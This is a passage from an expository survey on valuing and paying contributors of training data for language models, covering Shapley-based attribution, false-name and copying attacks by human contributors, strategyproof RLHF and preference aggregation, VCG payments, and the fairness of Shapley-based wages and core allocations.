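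Under this rule, dividing the same examples among more names can't change their total payment. But that total may still be higher than what an honest owner received before. In the example where the model needs A's two halves and B's labels, and each counts as one unit, A gets 2/3 even under one name. The payment therefore depends heavily on what counts as a unit. A contributor paid for conversations might gain by cutting each one into several preference pairs.

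Lee and colleagues tested both rules on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They then registered Google's images as two groups, of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. When each group was one player, splitting raised Google's and Sprite's shares so much that each brand's total exceeded Vodafone's for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo. The shares were stable under the faithful rule.

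### Estimating a group's total directly

Valuing each of a group's examples separately and adding up the estimates takes a lot of computation, because the errors accumulate. Lee and colleagues instead estimate the group's total value directly. They start with the group's proportional share of the full gain, so a group with a fifth of the examples starts with a fifth of that gain. They then correct this figure at each set size, according to whether sets with more of the group's examples perform better than sets with fewer.

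A random set of 100 examples will usually contain about 20 from this group, so the algorithm only has to measure the effect near that mix. It draws a set with about 20 of the group's examples, adds either one more from the group or one from outside, and records the difference in utility. For small sets, where this approximation is less accurate, it samples all the possible mixes.

When a group owns a fixed share of the data, the number of sets the algorithm must score grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, whereas adding up separate estimates requires roughly the square of the number of examples. In artificial games with 64 to 256 players and known values, the algorithm had lower errors overall than seven alternatives that used the same number of utility evaluations. Still, valuing 15,000 preference pairs would require training at least thousands of reward models. In-Run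 Data Shapley avoids this retraining, and its totals also don't depend on how a person divides their labels among accounts.

### Copied and altered data

If a contributor's value is the sum of the values of their individual examples, they can't raise it by splitting a fixed collection of data among several names, but they can by copying data. If A and B hold the same useful label and A submits it twice, the three labels are worth 1/3 each, so A gets 2/3 without needing a second name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call a general defence against both copying and splitting an open problem.

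They also point out that rules that discourage people from copying their own data may still reward people who copy someone else's. In the example with A, B and C, a stranger who copied A's labels would receive a Banzhaf value of 3.13, half of A's original 6.25. Under leave-one-out, the stranger would get nothing, but A's value would also fall to zero, so anyone with access to A's labels could destroy A's claim to payment.

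One possible defence is to change the utility function. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) replaces "conditioning by observation" with "conditioning by intervention". Conditioning by observation lets a copy earn credit for being correlated with useful data. The resulting market resists copying, but it was built for the input variables of forecasts, such as wind-power forecasts. Lee and colleagues note that such a utility function isn't always available.

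Contributors can also alter their data to make it look more valuable. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes two methods, tested on image classification and text generation. The first trains substitute models on similar data to find small changes that would increase payment, and it raised payments by at least 200 per cent. The second needs only the target model's predictions. It makes examples unusual, because many attribution methods give outliers high influence, and it raised payments by 185 to 643 per cent. A rule that is immune to regrouping does not prevent either attack, because both change the examples.

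### Valuing clusters instead of names

Burnat and Davidson try to remove copies before calculating any values. Their *quotient semivalues* work in four steps:

1. Link items that appear to be the same, using matching files, similar text or records of where the data came from.
2. Put all linked items into one cluster, including items linked only through others.
3. Replace each cluster with a representative, such as a single copy, and calculate Shapley or Banzhaf values with the clusters as players.
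4. Divide each cluster's value among the identities that supplied its items.

The last step can bring the problem back. If A, A's copy and B all fall into one cluster and the developer divides the cluster's value equally among the three names, A still gets 2/3 of it. The developer can avoid this by dividing the value according to who owns each distinct item, but then needs a rule for items that several people submitted.

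Burnat and Davidson prove that using false names brings no gain if the clusters, the representatives, and each real owner's share of each cluster stay the same. They tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight data providers, who each supplied 60 examples. The table gives the average factor by which each attack multiplied the attacker's payment, so 1 means no gain.

| Attack | Shapley, names as players | Raw Banzhaf, names as players | Shapley, clusters of similar items | Shapley, clusters by true owner |
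|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split into three names | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the gain from copying but did nothing against a clean split, in which the attacker's accounts share no items. Only knowing the true owner worked against a clean split. In practice, that requires linking accounts through payment details, behaviour, licences or identity checks. Paying each account equally did worst, at 2.40 for the clean split.

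Wrong links can make the defence worse than having none. Burnat and Davidson added random errors to correct clusters. When 40 per cent of the true links were missing, the gain from near copies rose only to 1.13. Wrongly linking 40 per cent of the pairs that belonged to different owners raised it to 2.46, compared with 1.71 for ordinary Shapley values in the same test. Much of this harm came from dividing value equally within clusters, which gave an attacker with several names several shares of value that other people had created. In another test with 20 per cent wrong links, dividing value by ownership of distinct items instead reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

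The right similarity threshold also differs between kinds of data. For film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 removed almost all of the gain from near copies. At 0.95, the method missed the copies, and the gain was 1.92. At 0.50, it merged unrelated providers, and the gain was 2.02. A developer would need to calibrate the threshold on the data being valued, and people who share a subject or a writing style would be the most likely to be harmed by a mistake.

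These results concern payments. If the developer trains the final model on every submitted copy, the copies still pull the model towards the attacker's labels. To prevent that, the developer has to use the same representatives, or the same limit on each cluster's weight, in the final training run.

### When the developer knows which item is the original

A developer with reliable records can keep copies as separate players but count originals first. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages only over orders in which each item arrives after the items it derives from. If a stranger copies B's labels, B's labels always arrive first, so the copy receives no value.

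The records have to be complete, though. Suppose A and B independently produced the same labels, and A adds a copy. If the only rule is that A's copy must follow A's original, three orders remain, and A's original comes first in two of them, so A still gets 2/3. If the copy must also follow B's labels, two orders remain and A is back to 1/2. The method also lets the developer give less trusted items larger weights, which pushes them later in the order. An extreme weight on A's copy would have the same effect as the extra rule. Contributors who supply the records themselves would have a reason to describe their copies as originals.

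### Is a matching label a copy?

These defences assume that the developer can recognise a copy. That is hard with preference pairs, because each label is just a choice between two responses. If 95 per cent of people prefer the same response, two annotators working independently will agree about 90 per cent of the time, so their agreement on one pair is very little evidence of copying.

A long record is more informative. If two strangers agree on each such pair with a probability of 90.5 per cent, they will agree on all of 200 shared pairs about twice in a billion times. Someone who copies a colleague's labels unchanged would therefore stand out, but someone who reverses one in ten at random would have an ordinary rate of agreement. To catch the second copier, the developer would have to check which pairs the two disagree on, since honest people should disagree more often on close pairs than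 on clear ones.

Independent agreement is also useful evidence, so removing it would damage the data. If seven people prefer the first response and three prefer the second, the ten labels indicate that about 70 per cent of people prefer the first. A clustering method that kept one representative of each label would leave one vote on each side, and the reward model would learn an even split. *Collaborative Data Acquisition* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2020) proposes a payment scheme, based on a modified Shapley value, that pays nothing for redundant data. That is sensible for its purpose of collecting the richest possible set of items such as images. But if the scheme were applied to preference labels, it would pay nothing to the people whose agreement makes a judgment reliable.

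Burnat and Davidson point out that a developer can't tell from the data whether identical labels come from one person with two accounts or from two people working honestly. A rule that divides one payment between the accounts keeps the one person from being paid twice, but it also gives two honest people half a payment each for independent work. To pay honest people in full and still deny the person with two accounts a second payment, the developer needs to know who the contributors are.

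The developer's control over the prompts makes copying a little harder. An annotator who receives randomly assigned pairs can't choose which labels to duplicate, as the seller of a finished dataset can. If the annotator opened a second account, they would mostly receive different pairs there and have to do the work of labeling them. They would then be splitting their data between accounts without duplicating it. Checks for similar items can't detect this, but it takes more effort than copying.

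Copied *responses* cause a separate problem, even if every label is honest. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-duplicates of a response can shift the scores that a standard reward model learns when people's preferences differ. The scores rank responses by their average win rate. Suppose people prefer response X to Y 80 per cent of the time and to Z 30 per cent of the time, giving X an average of 55 per cent. Adding two near-copies of Y raises X's average to 67.5 per cent, although nobody's opinion of X has changed. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, and prove that this limits the shift. Without this weighting, a source that supplies both prompts and responses could influence the model by choosing which near-duplicates to include.

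### When contributors keep their own data

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or firms train a model together without handing over their data. To score each coalition, the developer needs the members to take part in a new training run with the requested portion of their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that members can cheat during these runs. Sabotage doesn't harm the final model because it already exists by then.

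The trick is easiest to see with leave-one-out. Suppose the full model scores 80 and would score 79 without one portion of A's data. When the developer asks A to train without that portion, A spoils the rest of its data, and the score falls to 60. The portion then appears to be worth 20 points instead of 1.

The same trick works on Shapley values. A's total rises when sets with more than A's usual share of the data score higher, and falls when sets with less of A's data score higher. A can therefore secretly add data to the first kind of set and spoil data in the second. In experiments with three clients, whose data were divided into 11 or 12 blocks, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106 to 210 per cent. In one setting it increased the leave-one-out value by a factor of more than 500. The Banzhaf value, which resisted duplicate names, rose by 81 to 348 per cent.

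Zheng and colleagues propose *Truth-Shapley*, which calculates each client's value only from coalitions that include either all of that client's data or none. A second Shapley calculation then divides the client's value among its blocks. A client's payment therefore never falls when a coalition containing its full dataset scores higher, so the client has no reason to spoil any of its data. The attack gained nothing in any experiment. The proof assumes that each client believes its honest, complete dataset is the best it could use, which may not hold for a client who knows some of its labels are bad.

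Truth-Shapley treats each client as one player, and shell companies exploit this method. Faithful Group Shapley stops them by adding up the values of a client's parts. When those parts are blocks, however, the sum is the Shapley total that the attack raised by up to 210 per cent. The two theorems together imply that no rule can offer both protections here. Faithfulness and the other group axioms allow only the sum of the parts, while Zheng and colleagues prove that a truthful rule that is linear and efficient can't depend on coalitions containing part of a client's data. Developers who collect all the labels before valuing them don't have to choose between the two protections, because contributors then take no part in the retraining.

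## Do contributors have reason to report their true preferences?

Contributors who never copy their data or open a second account can still lie about which response they prefer. Some exaggerate their views to steer the model towards what they want. Others want a higher score, because it brings more pay or more work, so they hide their views whenever they expect the evaluator to disagree.

Suppose three contributors want a model's formality set at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the developer uses the average, 0.5. If the third contributor reports 2.1 instead, the average becomes 0.9, which is what they want. If the developer uses the median, honest reports give 0.4, and the third contributor can't raise it by reporting a higher number. Reporting a number below 0.4 would lower it. The median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting.

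A contributor who chooses between two responses can't report a number like 2.1, but can choose the more formal response every time instead of most of the time. There is some evidence that people misreport in similar settings. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite studies in which many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. They also give the example of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence.

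### How one contributor can steer a model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies contributors who want to steer the model. Each of k contributors labels n fixed preference pairs. A contributor's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A contributor lies by labeling the pairs as someone with different weights would. The developer wants the model that gives contributors the highest average reward.

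Their simplest example has two features, which we can call warmth and detail. Contributor 1 values only warmth, and contributor 2 values only detail. Response *a* has 0.5 of each, and response *b* has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. The developer estimates each contributor's weights separately and chooses the response with the higher total. Contributor 1 labels pairs of responses as if they disliked detail as much as they like warmth.

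| | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| True value to contributor 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to contributor 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value contributor 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the developer sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the developer's choice from *a* to *b*. Contributor 1 gains 0.25 and contributor 2 loses everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off contributor.

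The damage can be much larger. Suppose nine contributors each get a reward of about 1 from response *a* and nothing from *b*, while a tenth gets nothing from *a* and 0.01 from *b*. Response *b* also scores high on a feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth contributor labels as if they valued that feature nine times as much as each of the others values *a*'s good qualities, the developer chooses *b*, and the total true reward falls from about 9 to 0.01. The attack works because the other nine express mild preferences and the method lets one person express a very strong one. It also requires the tenth contributor to know roughly what the others want.

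### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that strategyproof methods can perform very badly. The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response and each voter becomes a contributor, who values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and the others at almost nothing. Any strategyproof way of training a model on these contributors' labels would also be a strategyproof way to run the election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategyproof voting rule that always picks a definite winner must either always follow the same voter's preferences or allow at most two of the candidates to ever win.

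Suppose a method always picks the response that the first of ten contributors likes most. Everyone else ranks that response last, and their favourite is the first contributor's second choice. The method then picks a response with a total value of 1, although another is worth almost 10. A method that can only pick from two responses fails when everybody wants a third.

Following the preferences of a randomly chosen contributor can also give poor results. If ten contributors each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, this method always picks a response that only one person values. With k contributors, a strategyproof method can therefore produce as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, and collecting more labels doesn't help. This is a worst case, and following one person's preferences does little harm when everyone wants similar things.

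### Taking the median of each feature

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, for example by making responses warmer without making them less detailed. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has three steps:

1. Estimate each contributor's weight on every feature from their labels, with a margin of error.
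2. Take the median weight for each feature, allowing every contributor's weights to lie anywhere within their margin.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the estimates were exact and each feature could be adjusted independently, the developer would supply as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. A contributor who wants more warmth would then have nothing to gain from lying. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the developer already supplies as much as possible. If it is negative, the contributor's own weight is above it, and exaggerating leaves the median unchanged. In the example with two contributors, however, the features are not independent, because more warmth means less detail.

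With real labels, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features, the most a contributor can gain by lying is proportional to

κ √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The factor κ is larger when the contributor's pairs reveal little about some of the models the developer could choose. The pairs have to be informative even about bad models, because a liar might steer towards one of them.

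The second bound limits how far the chosen model falls short of the best average reward. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is √(d/k) plus k√(d/n) times a factor for how well the pairs cover the best model. Adding contributors reduces the first term but increases the second. If their number doubles, each must supply about four times as many labels to keep the second term the same. With 100 contributors, ten features and a coverage factor of 1, each person would need to supply ten million labels to bring the second term down to 0.1. The method may do much better than its bound, but the bound guarantees little for a normal workforce.

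The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more people join. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 per cent like it strongly, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so the best model would supply the feature. But the median stays at −0.1 however many people the developer adds, so the method removes the feature.

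### When ordinary preference training is strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels, which limits how much one person can gain by exaggerating. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF is fully strategyproof if everyone always chooses the response they prefer. In their model, pooled training acts like a lottery in which one contributor decides each prompt.

Under Bradley–Terry, a contributor with a preference gap of 1 between two responses chooses the one they prefer 73 per cent of the time. If they are one of ten equal contributors and start choosing it every time, the model becomes about 2.7 percentage points more likely to give that response. Exaggerating more always helps a little more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. More decisive contributors have less to gain. With a gap of 5, an honest contributor already chooses the response they prefer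 99.3 per cent of the time, so exaggerating can add less than 0.1 percentage points. If honest contributors always choose the response they prefer, someone can lie only by choosing the one they like less, which makes the model give that response more often.

Always choosing the preferred response can be honest. Avoiding the other 27 per cent of choices improves the labels if those choices are slips, but hides how much the person cares if they reflect a weak preference. A method that uses only the direction of each preference loses that information. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this loss reduced welfare less in datasets where people agreed more.

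Weights based on Shapley values would break the guarantee of strategyproofness, because contributors could then change their weight by changing their labels.

Contributors' incentives also depend on how the developer uses the trained model. A standard reward model ranks responses roughly by average win rate, which amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this rule can give contributors a reason to lie. Suppose three contributors prefer Y to X and two prefer X to Y, while all five like Z least. With honest labels, Y has an average win rate of 80 per cent and X has 70. If the two supporters of X also mark Z as better than Y, Y's average falls to 60 per cent and X comes first. The lie works even though everyone's choices are perfectly decisive. But it helps them only if the developer always delivers the top-scoring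 response. In the lottery it would backfire, because it would sometimes make the model choose Z over Y.

### Weights that reward accurate predictions

A developer who later learns the truth can reward honesty by changing contributors' weights over time. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), contributors report the probability that one response is better than the other. The developer averages the reports using the current weights, trains the model with DPO, and learns from customers after release which response was better. In the 2026 paper, the later evidence is a physical fact, such as whether road sensors recorded congestion.

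Each contributor's weight then changes by the rule

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α sets how strongly errors count. Someone who thinks the first response has a chance p of being better, and reports r, expects a squared error of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

This expected error is smallest when r = p. A contributor with p = 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

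Other scores that seem reasonable can reward exaggeration. In an example from Hao and Duan, a contributor gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A contributor whose true belief is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more. Hao and Duan also prove that when a method estimates reliability from the labels themselves, contributors can raise their estimated reliability by siding with the majority.

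The median, which protects against steering, also fails when people want their own report to be the one chosen. If everyone else reports 0.3, no other report can be the median, so each person reports 0.3 whatever they believe. The 2024 paper shows that contributors can settle on any number this way.

Hao and Duan measure performance by *regret*, the developer's total squared error minus that of the contributor who turns out to be the most accurate. With N contributors and T rounds, they prove that regret is at most

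3 √( T ln N / 2 ).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. With 100 contributors and weekly updates, the bound after 50 weeks is 0.64 per round, while always guessing 0.5 would give an error of only 0.25. The bound falls to 0.05 only after about 8,300 rounds.

Results were better in the simulations, where the most accurate of five workers went from 20 per cent of the weight to over 90 per cent in 500 rounds. The developer doesn't need perfect evidence. If the evidence is wrong with probability at most ε, a contributor's best report is within ε of their true belief, and the average regret rises by at most 2ε.

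The 2024 simulations used Reddit posts but invented the contributors' preferences. For the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan trained GPT-2 to recognise whether radio channels were busy, using beliefs based on signal measurements. Their method had the highest win rate of those they compared. To calculate that rate, they counted the prompts that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, but didn't subtract those that training made it get wrong. Neither set of experiments shows how people respond to the incentive when they judge text.

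The proof also assumes that contributors care only about their total weight over time. Their influence depends on their share of everyone's weight, which the proof doesn't cover. A contributor who wants to steer the model could build up a large weight by reporting honestly on 990 ordinary prompts, then lie on the ten that matter to them.

### Charging groups for their influence

The developer can also use money to remove the incentive to steer. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as the hospitals in a city, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The developer trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

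Without payments, groups usually gain by lying. If a group likes some responses more than others but gives all of them a positive reward, it can always benefit by understating its reward for the one it likes least. The trained model then produces that response less often and the group's favourites more often.

Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool in auction theory. In its usual form, each participant pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose group 1 would gain 5 from model M and nothing from model P, while the other groups together would gain 2 from M and 4 from P. The developer chooses M because its total is higher, 7 against 4. Without group 1, the developer would have chosen P, so group 1 pays the 2 points the others lose and keeps a net gain of 3.

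If M were worth only 1 to group 1 and the group reported this honestly, the developer would choose P and the group would pay nothing. If the group claimed 5 instead, it would get M but pay 2 for something worth 1. When a group reports honestly, its net gain is the total with the group minus the best total without it. This equals its leave-one-out value when utility is the members' total welfare. With the payment included, each group wants the developer to maximise everyone's true total, so reporting honestly is its best choice whatever the others report.

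This also stops a group from overstating its size, although the proof takes the list of groups as given and doesn't cover a group that splits itself under false names. The proof also assumes that groups can express the value of a model in money and that the developer can find the model with the highest total value. Sun and colleagues prove that the payments still make honesty approximately optimal when the reports contain errors. In their experiments with real language models, groups could profit from lying when there were no payments, and the results supported using payments to prevent this.

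The payments go from the contributor to the developer, so they suit hospitals better than crowdworkers, who expect to receive money and may never use the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to the cost of billing.

### What Shapley-based pay rewards

A crowdworker who provides one label in ten thousand has little chance of influencing the model but may care a great deal about pay. If pay depends on a Shapley value measured against a target set, the contributor gains by predicting the evaluator's answer. This reasoning is based only on incentives, and nobody appears to have tested it on people paid according to the Shapley value of their preference labels.

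As with influence scores, the target set largely determines which of the two possible labels raises a contributor's value. A contributor who prefers the second response but thinks the evaluator probably prefers the first has reason to choose the first. Their own preference matters only as evidence of the evaluator's. Overlap with other contributors reduces the value they gain by conforming, but dissenting still doesn't raise their value.

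This incentive is harmless when there is a correct answer and the target set contains it. A contributor predicting which of two medication doses a panel of pharmacists will mark as right has to find out which dose is right. The incentive is also harmless when the developer hires people to apply its own standards, since their job is then to predict the developer's judgment. But if the target set has errors that contributors can anticipate, they have reason to repeat those errors. A contributor who notices that the evaluator favours long answers can pick the longer one without checking the dose.

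When the developer wants to know what people think, the incentive to match the target set can hide disagreement. Suppose seven of ten contributors find a joke acceptable, three find it offensive, and the target set records only the majority view. The seven can label honestly, but the three have a reason to lie if they know they are in the minority. If they do, the developer receives ten identical labels, and the reward model learns to be almost certain that people find the joke acceptable. Agreement between randomly chosen pairs of contributors rises from 53 to 100 per cent, so the labels score better on the usual quality checks even though they no longer record the disagreement. If the developer builds the next target set from these labels, it will also lack the minority view.

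Recording everyone's votes in the target set helps only partly. If 70 per cent of those votes call the joke acceptable but the model gives it a 90 per cent chance of being acceptable, a label of "offensive" earns more, even from someone who likes the joke. If the model gives it 50 per cent, a label of "acceptable" earns more. Contributors who can predict these errors would move the model towards the right average, but their labels would no longer show their own views. Those labels would also tell the developer nothing beyond what the target set already records, except on new prompts.

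Other scores based on agreement create the same incentive. Cai and Li note that most work on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals. Under their own filter for ordinary users, someone could look fully attentive without reading for content if they recognised the stronger of the two models by its style and chose it every time. The weights in Hao and Duan's 2024 paper reward people for predicting customers' preferences, which may differ from their own. The contributor who predicts customers best can end up with most of the weight, even on questions where customers disagree.

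Keeping the target set secret makes prediction harder, but contributors can still learn from their payments, and people in a minority often know they are in one. The developer could ask contributors which response they prefer and what share of people would agree. It could pay a fixed fee for the preference and reward the prediction using a squared-error score, like Hao and Duan's. The fixed fee gives contributors no financial reason to hide a minority view, but it also gives them no reason to read carefully. To encourage careful reading, the developer would need checks or a contract that rewards effort.

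## Would paying contributors by Shapley value be fair?

Under a fixed fee, someone who greatly improves a model earns the same as someone who damages it. Paying by Shapley value would distinguish between them, and Ghorbani and Zou had payment in mind when they applied the method to training data. Shapley's axioms determine how to divide points of accuracy, but dividing money by the same rule raises further questions, starting with what to do about negative values.

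### From points to dollars

Suppose the developer in the example with A, B and C has $900 to divide, or $100 for each of the 9 points the three contributors jointly add. Their Shapley values are 6.33, 6.33 and −3.67, so A and B would get $633 each and C would owe $367. Few annotators would accept a job that could leave them owing money. C may also be a careful worker whose tastes differ from those in the target set.

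The usual fix is to set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to fit the budget, which gives A and B $450 each and C nothing. This rule still satisfies efficiency (it pays out exactly $900), symmetry (it treats equivalent contributors alike) and the null-player axiom (it pays nothing to someone whose labels never matter). Since the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies those three axioms and additivity, the adjusted rule must violate additivity.

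Whether the developer pays for the combined score or for each score separately can reverse which contributor earns more. In the earlier example, contributor D is worth 4 points of helpfulness and −2 of harmlessness, and contributor E is worth 1 and 3. If the developer adds the two scores and pays $100 a point, D gets $200 and E gets $400. If the developer runs a separate budget for each score, D gets $400 for helpfulness and nothing for harmlessness, while E gets $100 for each. D's total is now $400 and E's is $200, although the labels, the model and the overall budget are the same.

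The repair also makes A and B pay for C's damage. If the developer had never hired C, the model would have gained 12 points, and A and B would have received $600 each at $100 a point. They lose $150 each because of a hiring decision they didn't make. The developer could instead pay A and B their full $633 each and C nothing. This would break efficiency, because the payments would total $1,267 for a model worth $900, but the developer, who chose C, would bear the loss.

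Setting a floor of zero on payments also means that some people get paid because of noise. Someone whose labels have no effect will get a positive estimate in about half of all training runs, and the negative estimates no longer offset those payments. Anyone with several accounts could also submit risky work under a separate one and abandon that account if the work did harm.

The rate of $100 per point is also an assumption. Suppose customers will pay $900 for any model that gains at least 9 points and nothing for a worse one. Recalculating the Shapley values in dollars gives A and B $600 each and C −$300. To get the dollar values right, the developer would have to know what every hypothetical model could have earned.

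### When many people can do the same work

Suppose a developer hires 50 equally good generalists, any one of whom could supply the same gain of 1, and one specialist who adds 0.2 to any group. Only the first generalist to join adds anything, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/50, or 0.02. The specialist's value is 0.2. At $1,000 for a gain of 1, each generalist earns $20 and the specialist earns $200. If everyone worked 20 hours, that is $1 an hour for each generalist and $10 for the specialist, even though the generalists together improve the model five times as much as the specialist does.

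This makes sense as a price signal. The developer doesn't need another generalist, and people can see from the high pay for the specialism where their work would help. If nine more people learned the specialism and their labels overlapped completely, each specialist would also earn 0.02, and the signal would disappear.

The Shapley value is harder to defend as a wage, because a generalist's pay depends on how many others the developer hired. Moving from 50 generalists to 100 halves each generalist's pay without changing anyone's work. The total for generalists stays at $1,000, so the developer has no financial reason to stop hiring them, and the workers bear the whole cost of the surplus. Existing contributors also gain by keeping newcomers out. Real contributions seldom overlap completely, but partial overlap has the same effects to a lesser degree.

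### Contribution, effort or time

People who think wages should reflect results will accept that pay depends partly on other workers, since a plumber's rates also depend on how many other plumbers there are. But annotators control little of what determines their Shapley value. The developer picks their prompts, the other annotators, the target set and the base model. Paying by Shapley value shifts the risk of bad choices from the developer to the annotators, who are less able to bear it.

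Paying by effort rewards annotators for reading and judging carefully, which they can control. Annotators who disagree with the majority earn as much as anyone else for the same care, and no one earns less because their labels duplicate someone else's. However, the developer can't see effort directly.

Paying by time is the easiest method to check and gives workers a predictable income. But it pays a slow worker more than a fast one for the same labels, and gives neither a reason to concentrate.

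Suppose A, B and C each label 300 pairs with equal care, taking 10, 20 and 15 hours respectively. The three principles divide the same $900 as follows.

| Paid by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, with negative values set to zero | $450 | $450 | $0 |
| Careful labels | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Hours | $200 | $400 | $300 |

If C's labels contradict the target set because C misread the instructions, paying C $0 is harsh but understandable. But if the developer asked for C's honest opinion, C did the job and should be paid.

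### How much belongs to contributors at all?

So far the contributors have divided the whole gain among themselves, but they didn't build the model. We can add the developer to the game as a player without whom every coalition is worth nothing. If each contributor adds a fixed amount, that amount now requires both the contributor and the developer, so whichever of the two arrives second gets credit for it. The developer arrives second in half of the orders, so its Shapley share is half of each contributor's amount, and therefore half of the total.

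Assif P K, Kennedy and Saniee (2023), in *Fair Allocation in Crowd-Sourced Systems*, work out the general case for a founder and a crowd of identical participants. Let f(s) be the value that the founder and s participants produce together. With n participants, the founder's Shapley value is

( f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n) ) / (n + 1),

because the founder is equally likely to arrive after any number of participants, and gets credit for everything that becomes possible on arrival. The founder's share therefore depends on how value grows with the size of the crowd. The table applies the formula to four patterns of growth, with a large crowd in the first three.

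| Value of s contributors with the developer | Developer's share | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to s² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Proportional to s | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Proportional to √s | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Any one of 50 is enough | 98% | 2% |

Assif P K and colleagues conclude that the crowd should usually get between half and two thirds. They consider services such as the navigation app Waze, where each new user can make the service more useful to the others, and they assume that this added value never levels off. Preference labels usually have diminishing returns, which puts them in the lower half of the table. In the last row, each generalist's value falls from 0.02 to about 0.0004.

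If the developer joins A, B and C in the game, the developer's value is 5.58 of the 9 points, or $558. A and B then get $258 each instead of $633, and C's debt falls from $367 to $175.

Counting the developer's costs can raise or lower its share. In the same model, every participant adds the same cost, and the formula divides the total cost equally between the founder and the crowd. Suppose revenue is 9 and costs are 3, so profit is 6. If revenue grows with s², the founder gets 3 of the revenue less 1.5 of the costs, or 25 per cent of the profit instead of a third. If revenue grows with √s, the founder gets 6 less 1.5, or 75 per cent instead of two thirds.

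The contributors' share also depends on who else counts as a player. Suppose each contributor adds a fixed amount of value, but training also requires a chip supplier that nobody can replace. The developer, the supplier and the contributors as a group then get a third each. If there is no such supplier but two interchangeable developers compete, the contributors together get two thirds and each developer gets a sixth. A company could lower the contributors' share by listing two of its own subsidiaries as separate indispensable players. Because the axioms don't specify who counts as a player, they can't determine how much of a model's revenue should go to the people who trained it.

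### Would any group do better by leaving?

Another test of a division of money, also from cooperative game theory, is whether any group of players could earn more on its own. A division of v(N) is in the *core* if no group could, meaning that every coalition S receives at least v(S) in total. Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* that this test suits a data market better than Shapley's axioms, because sellers who get less than they could earn elsewhere will leave.

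Many games, including this one, have no such division. A alone scores 10 and B alone scores 10, but all three contributors together score only 9, so no division of 9 points can satisfy both A and B. The *least core* relaxes the test by the smallest amount e that lets every coalition S receive at least v(S) − e. Here e is 3.5, and the only division that achieves it gives A and B 6.5 points each and C −4. These payments are close to the Shapley values, but C would owe slightly more under the least core.

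When several divisions are in the least core, Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squared payments. This version satisfies every Shapley axiom except additivity. They doubt that additivity matters for pay, since a developer can define one game for the whole target set. Without additivity, though, someone has to decide which scores to combine before paying anybody, as the D and E example shows. Yan and Procaccia also cite behavioural research in which the core predicted how people in markets divided money, while the Shapley value had weaker support.

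But annotators who leave can't take a trained model with them. The score v({A}) = 10 describes a model that the developer would have to train. If the developer is also a player, A and B produce nothing without it, and the core is very different. Suppose C has left and the remaining three share 12 points. The developer and B could produce 10 without A, so they must receive at least 10 together, which leaves A with at most 2. B also gets at most 2, so the developer gets at least 8. The Shapley values are 2.33 each for A and B and 7.33 for the developer.

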